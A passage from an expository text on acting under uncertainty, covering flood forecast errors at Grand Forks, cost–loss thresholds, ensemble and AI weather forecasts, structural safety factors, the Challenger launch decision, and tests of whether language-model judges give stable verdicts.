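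The 49-foot figure was close to a median, since the river had reached or passed the higher outlook figure in 6 of 12 springs, counting 1997. The National Weather Service's *Service Delivery* describes how repetition made the number seem more certain than it was. After a blizzard in early April, the service kept citing 49 feet before it had worked out the blizzard's effect, and many people assumed that the forecast already allowed for the new snow. Some residents also became complacent because the figure was only 0.2 feet above the 1979 flood, which the city had survived.

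The service could have estimated the likely error from its past outlooks. In the 11 earlier springs with an outlook for East Grand Forks, the root-mean-square error was 4.5 feet. If errors of that size follow a bell curve centred on zero, a 3-foot buffer leaves a 25 percent chance of flooding. The past results look better, because the largest errors were overestimates and the crest had exceeded the outlook by more than 3 feet in only one of the 11 springs, or 9 percent. Eleven cases are too few to choose between these figures, and none involved a river above its record level, but even 9 percent is a large risk for a city to take unknowingly.

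### The cost–loss rule

How large a risk justifies action depends on what protection costs. Suppose that protection costs C whether or not the flood comes, and that it prevents a loss of L if the flood does come. If the probability of a flood is p, going without protection costs pL on average. Protecting is cheaper when pL is greater than C, which means when

p > C / L.

This *cost–loss rule* is equivalent to the doctor's treatment threshold, C/(C + B). Protecting against a flood that does occur has a net benefit B = L − C, and substituting this into the threshold gives C/L.

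In a hypothetical town, the forecast crest is 3 feet below the top of the levee, the forecast error has a standard deviation of 4 feet, and extra protection would cost 5 percent of the loss from a flood. The chance of a flood, which is the flip probability here, is Φ(−3/4), or about 23 percent. That is well above 5 percent, so the town should protect itself even though the single best forecast is that it will stay dry. If a flood would cost $100 million, protection costs $5 million and going without it costs about $23 million on average.

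With this error, the town could safely skip protection only if the forecast crest were at least 6.6 feet below the top. For a forecast crest 3 feet below the top, the standard deviation of the error would have to be less than 1.8 feet.

Forecasts can also be biased. *Uncertainty in River Forecasts and Implications for Emergency Management* (Hoss, 2013) reports that past forecasts of US river levels tended to be too low, and more so at longer range. If the town's forecast is typically 1 foot too low, the real margin is 2 feet and the chance of a flood is 31 percent.

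L should include only the loss that the protection would prevent. Raising the town's levee by 3 feet would cut the chance of a flood from 23 to 7 percent, which saves 16 percent of the loss on average, still more than the 5 percent it costs. At Grand Forks, time was also short. As the forecasts rose in small steps, crews kept preparing to add one more foot, until it was too late to shift their effort to critical buildings and higher neighbourhoods. Fargo, farther upstream, had sacrificed some streets to save the rest of the city.

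The same flood forecast can justify an easy precaution but not a disruptive one. A family that can carry its valuables upstairs in an hour should do so at a much lower probability of flooding than would justify evacuating a hospital. Pielke concluded that local officials should decide how much risk to take, and that the weather service should tell them how uncertain its forecasts are. The service now publishes probabilities, and its January outlook put the chance of minor flooding at Grand Forks above 65 percent (National Weather Service, 2026). But to use the cost–loss rule, a city needs the probability that the river will reach the level at which the city's own defences fail.

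### How small errors grow

The size of the error isn't the same every day, because the atmosphere is chaotic. In 1963 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz showed that two runs of a simple weather model could start almost identically and end up completely different. This is the *butterfly effect*. While an error is small, it grows roughly exponentially. If it starts at e₀ and doubles every d days, then after t days it is about

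e₀ · 2^(t/d).

An error of 0.1 degrees that doubles every 2 days grows to 3.2 degrees in 10 days. Halving the starting error delays this by only 2 days.

Better measurements may eventually extend forecasts by even less, because errors in small features such as individual clouds grow faster than errors in large weather systems. If each halving of the starting error added half as much time as the one before, gains of 2 days, 1 day, half a day and so on would never total more than 4 days. Lorenz argued in 1969 that this kind of error growth limits useful forecasts of daily weather to about two weeks.

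*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) challenges that limit. The researchers used an AI model to adjust the starting conditions of past forecasts, and the adjusted forecasts were skilful for at least 33 days. But these were hindcasts, so the researchers knew how the weather had turned out and could adjust the starting conditions to fit. The same adjustments helped a second AI model less, which suggests that they partly corrected faults in the first model.

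### Ensemble forecasts

Forecasters can estimate how fragile today's forecast is by running a model many times from slightly different starting conditions. The set of runs is an *ensemble*, and each run is a member. If a river overtops its levee in 12 of 50 members, the estimated chance of a flood is 24 percent. Two ensembles can have the same average crest, 3 feet below the top of the levee, but different chances of a flood. The chance is about 0.1 percent if the members' standard deviation is 1 foot, and about 23 percent if it is 4 feet.

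Fifty ensemble members are rather few for a decision with a low probability threshold. If the true chance of a flood is 5 percent, there is an 8 percent chance that no member will show one. With 1,000 members, the random error in a 5 percent estimate falls from about 3 percentage points to 0.7.

Adding members to an ensemble forecast doesn't correct an error that they all share. After 1997 the weather service began to calculate flood probabilities from 40 years of precipitation records, as the National Research Council describes. Using this method in 1997 would have produced a range of flows at Grand Forks, but the same faulty rating curve would have converted every flow into a level that was too low.

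### How well AI ensembles estimate their own error

Large ensembles take much less computing with AI models. In July 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) began running an AI ensemble of 51 forecasts alongside its physics-based one (ECMWF, 2025). Each AI forecast takes less than a minute on a single graphics chip, according to ECMWF's *Machine Learning Process for AIFS ENS*.

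The first AI weather models were poorly suited to ensembles. Developers trained them to minimise squared error, which favours smooth forecasts close to the average of the possible outcomes. ECMWF explains that the forecasts in an ensemble then differ too little. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) found that models of this type, such as Pangu-Weather, also fail to reproduce the fast early growth of tiny errors. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026) found faster growth in a version of Pangu-Weather that forecasts in steps of one hour instead of 24, but that version is less accurate, so realistic error growth is a poor guide to accuracy.

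Developers now train weather models to produce a realistic range of outcomes. To check that range, researchers divide the standard deviation of an ensemble of forecasts, called its spread, by the error of the ensemble's average. A ratio of 1 is ideal, and a lower one means the range is too narrow. In *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025), Google DeepMind's FGN had ratios close to 1 at all forecast lengths, and the company's older GenCast did slightly worse over the first 5 to 7 days. The ensemble in *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) had average ratios of 0.96 to 0.97 over 10 days for five of six variables and 0.92 for temperature near the ground.

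Other ensembles are further off. *U-Cast* (2026) reports overconfidence in its model's shorter forecasts of pressure and wind, while ECMWF lists too much spread as a known issue with its AI ensemble. For rainfall over the next few hours, the model in *Physics-Guided Flow-Map Matching for Precipitation Nowcasting* (2026) had a ratio of 0.43. Such overconfidence is common in radar-based forecasts.

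These ratios can affect whether the hypothetical town protects itself. If the forecast's true error is 4 feet, an ensemble with a ratio of 0.96 would put the chance of a flood at 22 percent instead of 23. One with a ratio of 0.43 would put it at 4 percent, just below the 5 percent threshold, and the town would do nothing.

A good average ratio can also hide errors in particular places or kinds of weather. Asch, Rossellini and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction*, tested GenCast, NeuralGCM (which combines AI with physics) and ECMWF's AI ensemble. They checked how often temperature and precipitation in 2022–2024 fell inside ranges that should have contained them 90 percent of the time. The ranges were generally too narrow, and all three models did worse on extremes.

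Their remedy is to adjust the range after each outcome. A miss widens later 90 percent ranges by nine times as much as a hit narrows them, so the range settles where one outcome in ten falls outside. Asch and colleagues prove that this gives the right hit rate in the long run. The proof doesn't cover extreme days on their own, such as those with floods or heatwaves, when decisions often depend on the forecast. The correction improved the forecasts for extreme days, but they still fell short.

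AI ensembles can still forecast extreme weather better than physics-based ones. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, compared four AI ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on weather that broke local monthly records over land in 2022. The AI ensembles scored better for record heat and cold at almost every forecast length from 2 to 10 days. Their advantage for wind shrank as the records became more extreme. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) also found that AI models did better for heat. But Van Velthoven and colleagues found that a model with better scores could still give probabilities that were too high or too low overall. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) found that ECMWF's physics-based ensemble gave more reliable ranges for ordinary wind speeds than its AI ensemble.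 A user with a 5 percent threshold should therefore check how often the event has followed forecasts of about 5 percent for the same place and variable.

### False alarms

Even with perfect probabilities, the cost–loss rule produces many false alarms. In the hypothetical town, the river would stay within its levees after 77 of every 100 such warnings. At a probability just above 5 percent, it would do so after 19 of every 20. The town still saves money on average, but its residents mostly see precautions that turn out to be unnecessary.

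In late February 2001, computer models showed a major snowstorm reaching the US East Coast about a week later. Five days ahead, a television forecaster in Philadelphia spoke of 16 to 20 inches. Airlines cancelled flights and moved aircraft before the storm had formed, and schools closed. Parts of New Hampshire got 40 inches of snow, but the big cities from New York to Washington escaped the worst, and private forecasters there criticised the weather service for overestimating the storm. The National Research Council suggests that officials and the media had overcompensated after a storm surprised them in January 2000.

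The Red River has had false alarms too. In 2013 the weather service's early outlook for Fargo and neighbouring Moorhead was a crest of 38 to 42 feet, and 42 feet would have been a record. The river stayed well below that range, and Gunderson (2013), in *Myriad factors led to off-base Fargo-Moorhead flood predictions*, called the flood perhaps one of the most overpredicted.

Studies disagree about whether people stop responding after false alarms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. Where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12 to 29 percent higher. Simmons and Sutter inferred that people had ignored warnings, but they measured casualties, not behaviour. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States and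 found that a county's actual false-alarm rate did not predict whether residents said they would take shelter. Most respondents didn't know the rate and thought warnings were more accurate than they were. They may also act differently in a storm than they said they would.

A town can include lost trust in the cost–loss rule. If each false alarm does future harm worth F, the threshold rises from C/L to

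(C + F) / (L + F).

With C and F each at 5 percent of the loss, the threshold is 9.5 percent. At a 23 percent chance of flooding, the town should still protect itself unless a false alarm does harm worth more than about 23 percent of the flood loss. Missed floods also damage trust, which lowers the threshold again. MPR News' *Lessons from the flood* (2007) quotes a woman in East Grand Forks whose husband wrote something unprintable on their house after the 1997 flood.

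Giving people the probability of an event may reduce the harm from false alarms. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, asked volunteers to decide each night whether to salt a town's roads against ice, with advice from a computer. Volunteers who received more false alarms followed the advice less and made worse decisions, although a small reduction in false alarms made no significant difference. Volunteers whose forecast included the probability of freezing made better decisions and were more willing to follow the advice.

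## Engineering: leaving room for error

An engineer can usually choose how strong to make a bridge. If nobody can predict the load precisely, the engineer makes the bridge strong enough to survive any likely error in the prediction. This moves the threshold, the load at which the bridge fails, away from the estimate instead of trying to perfect the estimate. The 3-foot buffer on the Grand Forks levees was this kind of margin, and so is a limit that an AI developer sets below the level of ability it considers dangerous.

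### Safety factors and the reliability index

The *safety factor* of a structure is its strength divided by the load it has to carry. A cable that can hold 150 tonnes and carries 100 has a safety factor of 1.5. The number is easy to calculate and to write into a building code, but it ignores the uncertainty in both quantities. The *reliability index* includes it:

reliability index = (mean strength − mean load) / √(strength spread² + load spread²),

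where each spread is a standard deviation. This is the margin divided by the error. If strength and load follow independent bell curves, the probability of failure is therefore Φ(−reliability index), the same formula as for the flip probability.

Suppose cables of one type have an average strength of 150 tonnes with a spread of 15, and the heaviest load on them averages 100 tonnes with a spread of 20. The combined spread is 25, the index is 50/25 = 2, and the failure probability is 2.3 percent. If the manufacturer and the operator halve both spreads, the safety factor stays at 1.5, but the index rises to 4 and the failure probability falls to about 3 in 100,000.

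Now suppose the engineer has underestimated the load, and the true average is 10 percent higher, at 110 tonnes:

| | Original spreads | Halved spreads |
|---|---|---|
| Safety factor, as calculated | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Reliability index, as calculated | 2 | 4 |
| Failure probability, as calculated | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| Failure probability with the true load | 5.5% | 0.07% |

The cable with halved spreads is still about 80 times less likely to fail than the other, but the mistake has multiplied its failure probability by 22, compared with 2.4 for the cable with the original spreads. A very low calculated probability depends on accurate estimates of the average load and strength, and on the far ends of the bell curves, where engineers have few measurements. It also leaves out blunders such as a misread drawing. Engineers can trust the index more for comparing similar designs than for predicting how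 often they will fail.

The formula also helps the engineer choose what to improve. Halving only the spread in the load would cut the original failure probability from 2.3 to 0.28 percent, while halving only the spread in strength would cut it to 1.0 percent. The spread in the load matters more because it is larger and the formula squares both. If the engineer can't reduce either, raising the average strength to 200 tonnes, a safety factor of 2, also gives an index of 4, provided the stronger cables vary no more than the old ones.

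### Why thin shells buckle early

A flaw too small to notice can halve the strength of some structures. The best-known case is a thin-walled cylinder that carries a load on its end, such as a rocket's fuel tank. An empty drinks can may support a person who steps onto it carefully, then collapse when somebody taps its side.

For a perfect metal cylinder, theory puts the stress at which the wall buckles at about

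0.605 · E · t / r,

where E is the stiffness of the metal, t the thickness of the wall and r the radius. Real cylinders did much worse. Hutchinson and Koiter (1970), in *Postbuckling Theory*, recall that in the early 1900s thin shells often buckled at as little as a quarter of the theoretical load. NASA's *Buckling of Thin-Walled Circular Cylinders* (2020) mentions loads as low as 10 percent of theory, and wide scatter even when one researcher tested cylinders that were supposed to be identical.

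When a flat plate buckles, it bends gradually and can keep taking more load, but a cylinder can suddenly fold into a dimpled shape that supports far less than the straight wall did. Around 1940, Theodore von Kármán and Hsue-shen Tsien showed that such folded shapes are possible at loads well below the theoretical limit, so a small flaw can make a cylinder fold before it reaches that limit.

The Dutch engineer Warner Koiter then worked out how much a small flaw costs. His formula for a cylinder covers ripples that run around the wall in the most harmful pattern. Let d be the height of the ripples as a fraction of the wall's thickness, and P the buckling load as a fraction of the theoretical one. For a typical metal,

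(1 − P)² = 2.48 · d · P.

| Ripple height, as a share of wall thickness | Load carried, as a share of theory |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 1% | 85% |
| 5% | 70% |
| 10% | 61% |
| 20% | 50% |
| 50% | 35% |

Strength falls fastest near the perfect shape. Ripples of 1 percent of the wall's thickness lower it by 15 percentage points, while going from 20 to 21 percent lowers it by less than one. This makes the strength of a nearly perfect cylinder especially hard to predict. Suppose an inspector can measure ripples to within 5 percent of the wall's thickness. A cylinder that appears perfect could carry from 70 to 100 percent of the theoretical load, but one with ripples of about 50 percent would carry between 33 and 36 percent.

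Koiter's formula is accurate only for small ripples, and most real flaws have a less harmful shape. Within those limits, experiments support the theory. Hutchinson and Koiter describe five cylinders into which researchers had machined ripples of known height, and the buckling loads agreed well with more detailed calculations. Other researchers made nearly perfect cylinders, which buckled very close to the theoretical load. The theoretical load itself falls by about half if the cylinder's ends are free to slide sideways around the rim, even along a small part of it.

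A single dent can be harder to judge than a regular ripple. *The Origin of Imperfection Sensitivity in the Buckling of Cylindrical Shells* (Yang and Schneider, 2026) reports simulations of cylinders with one dent, in which a deeper or wider dent was not always worse. In one set, the dent was as deep as the wall was thick, and the cylinder was squeezed to half the shortening at which a perfect one would buckle. It buckled only if the dent's width was between 0.82 and 0.99 times the natural length of a buckle. An inspector who rejects every dent above a certain size could therefore pass a cylinder weaker than the rejected ones.

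The largest flaw was a better predictor of buckling in hemispheres under pressure. *The most severe imperfection governs the buckling strength* (2024) found that the deepest of many dents determined when the shell buckled, and that removing it made the shell stronger. It also describes earlier tests on spheres in which removing the worst defects raised the strength from about 5 percent to 86 percent of the theoretical value.

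### NASA's reduction factors

A designer can't measure the dents in a tank that nobody has built yet. The usual solution is to calculate the load for a perfect cylinder and multiply it by a reduction factor, which engineers call a *knockdown factor*. For plain cylinders under an end load, NASA recommends

factor = 1 − 0.901 · (1 − e^(−√(r/t)/16))

for walls with a radius less than 1,500 times their thickness. The factor is 58 percent when the radius is 100 times the thickness, 32 percent at 500 times and 22 percent at 1,000 times.

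The curve runs along the lower edge of most of the results from about 200 compression tests between 1928 and 1960. NASA published its guidance in 1965 and revised it in 1968. In the latest revision, issued in late 2020, NASA kept the formula for early design work but warned that it can be far too cautious for modern structures, because the old test cylinders were made with the manufacturing methods of their time. In high-precision tests, cylinders now often reach 70 to 90 percent of the theoretical load.

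The 2020 revision therefore adds two methods. The first uses Koiter's curve to find the ripple height that would explain the old factor, then calculates how much ripples of that height would weaken the new design. This helps with cylinders with stiffening ribs, which are usually less sensitive to flaws. The second is a detailed computer model that includes measured flaws, or the worst flaws the manufacturer expects. NASA recommends that such a model predict the buckling load in validation tests to within 10 percent.

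Designers apply a separate safety factor only to loads that push the structure towards buckling. Pressure inside a tank can help hold the wall in shape, so multiplying it by 1.5 would make the tank look stronger than it is. The designer therefore has to know which direction of error would do harm before adding a margin.

Like a fixed safety factor, a fixed reduction factor can correspond to very different failure probabilities. *A Physics-informed Neural Network Approach for Robust Buckling Load Prediction* (2026) points out that NASA's factors for cones do not explicitly account for manufacturing quality or the reliability the designer wants. It used 133 tests on plastic cones to train and evaluate a model that sets a factor for a chosen level of reliability, and the resulting factors were less conservative. Reduction factors are still the standard method, according to *A Hybrid Gaussian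 Process-Extreme Gradient Boosting Machine Learning Framework* (2026), which proposes a similar approach for spherical caps.

### What a margin costs

A cautious reduction factor makes a rocket heavier. The load a cylinder can carry is proportional to the reduction factor times the square of the wall's thickness. Suppose a manufacturer's cylinders have a radius 1,000 times their wall thickness and reliably carry 70 percent of the theoretical load. A designer who has to use NASA's formula would need to make the wall about 57 percent thicker, and the cylinder that much heavier, to carry the same load. On a structure that goes all the way to orbit, every extra kilogram replaces a kilogram of cargo.

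Each increase in a margin also improves safety less than the one before. With the original spreads, raising the cable's average strength from 150 to 175 tonnes cuts the failure probability from 2.3 to 0.13 percent. Another 25 tonnes cuts it to 0.003 percent. If a failure would cost $10 million, the first increase saves about $214,000 on average and the second about $13,000. If each increase costs $50,000, only the first is worth making, unless the engineer has probably underestimated the load or the spreads.

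### The Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of the booster rockets, where rubber rings called O-rings should have formed a seal. The evening before the launch, NASA and the boosters' manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, held a three-hour teleconference about whether cold weather could stop the O-rings from sealing. The forecast was 31°F, and the coldest earlier launch had been at 53°F.

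The participants studied a graph of the seven launches on which heat had damaged O-rings in this type of joint. The coldest launch had the most damage, but a launch at 75°F had two damaged rings, and the points formed a rough U. The group concluded that past launches gave no evidence of a temperature effect. Some participants still wanted to wait until it was warmer than 53°F, and the engineer Roger Boisjoly argued from the physical evidence that temperature mattered. In its final message to NASA, Thiokol called the temperature data "not conclusive" and recommended launching on schedule.

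The graph showed how many O-rings were damaged on each launch with damage. It left out the 16 launches without damage, because the people who prepared it thought those launches gave no information about the effect of temperature, so it could not show how often damage occurred. Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley included them in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989), whose introduction Cherry reprints in *Challenger*. All 16 were at 66°F or above. O-rings were damaged on all four launches below 65°F, but on only three of the 19 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest launches would all be among the seven with damage would be about 1 in 250.

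Dalal and his colleagues then estimated that the probability of a joint failing catastrophically was at least 13 percent at 31°F and at least 2 percent at 60°F. These estimates are uncertain, especially the one for 31°F, which is 22 degrees colder than any launch in the data.

The right decision was much clearer than the size of the risk. Waiting for 60°F would have lowered the risk by about 11 percentage points. By the cost–loss rule, waiting was worthwhile unless the delay cost more than 11 percent of the loss of a shuttle and its crew. Even if a delay had cost as much as 1 percent of that loss, launching in the cold would have been right only if the cold added less than 1 percentage point to the risk. Nobody at the teleconference had data to support such a low figure. "Not conclusive" was a reasonable description of the graph, but the uncertainty was a reason to wait, because a delay would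 have cost so little compared with the possible loss.

This is easier to see in hindsight. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* notes that the damage at 75°F seemed to contradict the engineers' argument, and that it is unclear how much of the data anyone had gathered in one place by then. The people with the final say also knew less than the engineers. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, they had not heard that Thiokol first advised against launching below 53°F, or that its engineers still objected after its managers changed that advice. The commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts.

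### How margins erode

The first warnings about the joint had come more than eight years before the launch. NASA had chosen Thiokol in 1973 largely because its bid was the cheapest, although the company ranked last of four for design and development. Thiokol expected the joint to close more tightly when the rocket fired. In a 1977 test it opened instead, and Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, reported that leaving the design unchanged would be "unacceptable". Thiokol did not believe the opening would cause serious trouble.

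On the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, hot gas eroded 0.053 inches of an O-ring that it should never have touched. No later inspection found deeper damage to a main O-ring in this type of joint, yet no one reported it at the top-level readiness review for the next flight. In 1982 managers at Marshall accepted that the backup O-ring would stop working once the pressure passed 40 percent of its maximum. They changed the joint's official risk category, but the flights continued. The Presidential Commission found that as damage recurred, NASA and Thiokol increased the amount they considered acceptable.

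The design allowed for no burning of the O-rings, so any burning meant that the engineers had misunderstood the joint. They then had no sound basis for calculating how much more damage it could take. A partly burned O-ring that still held was therefore not proof of spare capacity, though it could look like it.

A run of successes is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If every launch had a 5 percent chance of disaster, there would still be a 31 percent chance of 23 safe launches in a row. At the usual 5 percent significance level, 23 safe launches rule out only failure rates above about 12 percent. That limit applies only to launches under similar conditions, and none of the 23 had taken place near freezing.

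The same mistake can use up a margin that was generous to begin with. Suppose a company builds one tower a year with an average strength of 150 units and a spread of 7.5. The load on the first tower averages 100 units with a spread of 10. Each time a tower survives its first year, the company lets the next one carry 5 units more:

| Tower | Average load | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.003% |
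| 2 | 105 | 0.016% |
| 3 | 110 | 0.07% |
| 4 | 115 | 0.26% |
| 5 | 120 | 0.8% |

There is a 99 percent chance that all five towers survive, although the fifth is about 260 times as likely to fail as the first. The company will almost certainly see no failures while it loses most of its protection against them. If it continues in the same way, the seventh tower will have a 5.5 percent chance of failing.

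A company that thinks its margin is too large can test the strength directly, for instance by loading a tower until it collapses. For the steel cases of the same shuttle boosters, NASA engineers put the measured shape of the cases into a computer model and compared its results with a full-scale buckling test. They could then make the cases lighter than the old reduction factors allowed.

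## Testing whether an AI model's judgment is stable

Someone who relies on an AI model's judgment can test whether it is stable by changing a question slightly and checking whether the answer changes. Most of the research concerns *large language models*, AI systems that produce text. Companies now use these models as judges, for example to grade other models' answers or to decide whether a post is harmful.

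A model can change its answer because the question is close, or because the model is unsteady, meaning its answer depends on things that shouldn't matter. Suppose a lender approves loans for people who earn at least $40,000 a year. A model decides using documents that show an applicant's income with a standard error of $2,000.

| | Income of about $60,000 | Income of about $41,000 |
|---|---|---|
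| Steady model | Approves in 100 of 100 runs and is almost certainly right | Approves in 100 of 100 runs, with a 31% chance of being wrong |
| Unsteady model | Approves in 80 of 100 runs, although the case is easy | Approves in 60 of 100 runs, and the case really is close |

A steady, confident model answering a close question is the most dangerous case for an overseer, the person or AI system that judges whether another's answer is acceptable. An overseer who asks an unsteady model the same question several times will probably notice a problem. A steady model gives the same answer every time, and the overseer can easily mistake that consistency for evidence about the applicant. The 31 percent comes from the documents, and asking again adds no information to them.

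Consistency is still useful when the right answer is clear. In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro followed the law in every run of a set of accident cases, while human judges did so less than 75 percent of the time. But if the law allowed two defensible answers, the same consistency would hide how difficult the case was.

### Six tests, in order

| Test | What it can reveal | What it misses |
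|---|---|---|
| 1. Repeat the question | Random variation in the answers | Mistakes the model makes every time |
| 2. Swap the order of the options | A preference for one position | Other irrelevant influences, such as length |
| 3. Reword the question without changing its meaning | Dependence on wording or layout | Errors in the facts |
| 4. Vary the facts within their error | A close question, even if the model is steady | Missing facts, and errors nobody has estimated |
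| 5. Ask a different model | Mistakes peculiar to one model | Mistakes that the models share |
| 6. Present a good argument for the other side | Overlooked considerations, and answers the model abandons too easily | Whether the model was right to change its answer |

Repeating, reordering or rewording a question should never change the answer, so any change counts against the model. If the question is close, however, varying the facts should change the answer. It helps to repeat questions first, because the results are a baseline for the other tests. If a model changes 20 percent of its answers when asked the same questions again, a 23 percent change after rewording is little evidence that the wording matters.

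### Repeating the question

An AI model often gives different answers to the same input even when its *temperature*, the setting that controls how much randomness goes into its choice of words, is zero. At that setting, it should always choose the word it rates most likely and therefore repeat itself exactly. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, asked GPT-4.1 which of two other models had given the better answer to each of 500 mathematics and programming questions. When Yorke reran the test at temperature zero with nothing changed, the outcome (a win, a loss or a tie) changed on 21.2 percent of the questions. The overall score moved by only about one point out of 100, because changes in opposite directions mostly cancelled out.

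The judge rated each pair on a five-point scale, with 0 for a tie and 2 for a strong preference. Yorke averaged the ratings from both orders of the answers, and the smaller this average, the more often a rerun changed the outcome:

| Strength of preference | Outcomes that changed on a rerun |
|---|---|
| 0 | 43.4% |
| 0.5 | 33.8% |
| 1 | 17.6% |
| 1.5 | 4.3% |
| 2 | 5.5% |

Yorke measured the strength of preference in a separate run, so the pattern isn't a result of selecting the unstable questions afterwards. But the pattern does depend on the judge's own assessment of which answers are close.

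Some judges are much steadier than others. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judges ten times each at temperature zero. On one set of questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13 percent of its verdicts, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 5 to 10 percent. Even ten runs can miss instability. If a model gives its less common answer 10 percent of the time, there is a 35 percent chance that all ten runs will agree.

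Making a judge's verdicts more repeatable doesn't necessarily make them better. When Yorke told GPT-4.1 to give its verdict without reasoning first, reruns changed only 5.6 percent of outcomes. But 41.6 percent of outcomes differed from those under the original instructions, mainly because the judge called ties on 43.5 percent of questions, up from 18.5 percent. The reruns couldn't show which instructions produced more accurate verdicts.

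### Rounding errors

Rounding is one likely reason a model gives different answers to identical questions. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so adding the same numbers in a different order can produce a slightly different total. A service that handles many requests together may not add the numbers in the same order each time. Ayyagari considers this a likely cause of the changed verdicts but did not test it.

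In *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026) made tiny changes to the inputs of two models, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. The smallest changes were rounded away and left the output identical. Slightly larger ones caused rounding errors that grew unpredictably during the calculation. Still larger changes affected the output more than the rounding errors did.

Rounding is most likely to affect the answer when two candidate words are nearly tied. Islam and colleagues took the phrase "The capital of France is" and adjusted the numbers that represent it inside the model until the top two words were almost tied. They then moved those numbers by about a hundred-millionth in many small steps. The top word differed between neighbouring points about 16 percent of the time. On ordinary prompts, the top word usually kept a clear lead.

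A long answer gives the model many chances to reach a near-tie. If each of 1,000 words had a 1 in 1,000 chance of changing, the chance that at least one changed would be 63 percent, and the reasoning after it could then differ. This could help explain why Yorke's judge was less repeatable when it reasoned before giving a verdict.

### Swapping the order of the options

A judge's preference for one position works like a bonus. Suppose the judge adds 0.3 points to whichever answer comes first. An answer that is 1 point better will win in either order, but if two answers are only 0.2 points apart, whichever comes first will win. Swapping the order therefore identifies the pairs whose difference in quality is smaller than the bonus.

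*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) tested whether the order of two answers affects an AI judge's choice, using deliberately similar answers made by asking GPT-3.5 each question twice. Most of the judges favoured the first answer. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites later research by Shi and colleagues, which found that order matters most when the difference in quality is small. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) reports that how close two answers are in quality also affects how often judges contradict themselves on a rerun or disagree with people. It argues that these close pairs often matter least for ranking models. They can still matter a great deal to an overseer deciding a single case.

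Position bias varies widely between models. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had little preference for either position, but the small model Qwen 3 8B chose the answer in one position 69 percent of the time. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), judges on average gave consistent verdicts in both orders for only 60 percent of English comparisons and 73 percent of Urdu ones. When people called a tie but the judge picked a winner, it picked the longer answer 69 percent of the time. Swapping the order of the answers can't reveal that preference, because the same answer is longer in both orders.

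Claude Haiku 4.5 was the steadiest of Ayyagari's judges on reruns, but *BayesJudge* (2026) found that it had a strong order bias when comparing summaries. Its verdicts in the two orders differed in 908 comparisons. In 794 of these it chose whichever summary came second, and in only one it chose whichever came first. Repeating the question with the summaries in the same order would not have revealed this bias.

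### Rewording the question

Changes in wording can affect groups of models as well as single ones. *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions* (Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim, 2026) studied committees of five AI agents that debated for 20 rounds and then chose one of three policies. The study used 12 scenarios on immigration, health, income, climate, speech and AI governance, each in 20 versions with the same facts and options: the original, ten rephrasings and nine reformatted copies.

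The researchers first made the committees repeatable by running a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on a single graphics chip with all the settings fixed. Exact reruns then matched word for word, but different versions of a scenario often led to different decisions. The decisions usually varied less when the agents judged independently, so debate seems to have magnified the effect of the wording.

Shimao and colleagues also ran committees of AI agents on commercial services, repeating the same prompts at temperature zero, and measured how far a committee's preferences differed between runs, on average. In one health scenario, their estimated growth rates imply that this distance grew about 1.5-fold between rounds 3 and 20 when all five agents used GPT-4.1-mini, and about fivefold when they used five different models. Giving the agents in the mixed committee distinct roles reduced the growth to about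 2.4-fold, but roles increased it when all five agents used the same model. Letting the agents see fewer of the earlier arguments slowed the growth in all four scenarios.

A rewording test must account for outcomes that change even when the instructions stay the same. When Yorke added a short description of the task to the judge's instructions, 23.3 percent of outcomes changed. About 19.5 percent had changed in reruns with the original instructions, so the description accounted for only about 4 percentage points.

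### Varying the facts within their error

To test the $41,000 loan application, an overseer could draw 100 incomes from a bell curve centred on $41,000 with a standard deviation of $2,000, and ask the model about each. A steady model that applies the rule correctly will approve about 69 and refuse about 31. This reveals the 31 percent flip probability, which asking the original question 100 times would have missed.

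The pattern of answers also helps distinguish a close question from an unsteady model. A steady model refuses below some income and approves above it, while an unsteady one might approve at $40,500, refuse at $41,500 and approve again at $42,500. Asking about each income several times makes the difference clearer.

*Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) defines a similar measure for prediction models, the *local discrepancy*. It takes random points near a case and calculates how often a set of models' predictions at those points differ from a reference model's prediction for the case itself. The nearby points have to be realistic. If the documents omit a second job, points near the stated income won't include the true figure.

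### Equally accurate models that disagree

Two models can be equally accurate and still disagree about many people. If each gives the right yes-or-no answer in 90 percent of cases, they never disagree when they are wrong about the same people, but they disagree in 20 percent of cases when their errors don't overlap. Researchers call this disagreement *predictive multiplicity*.

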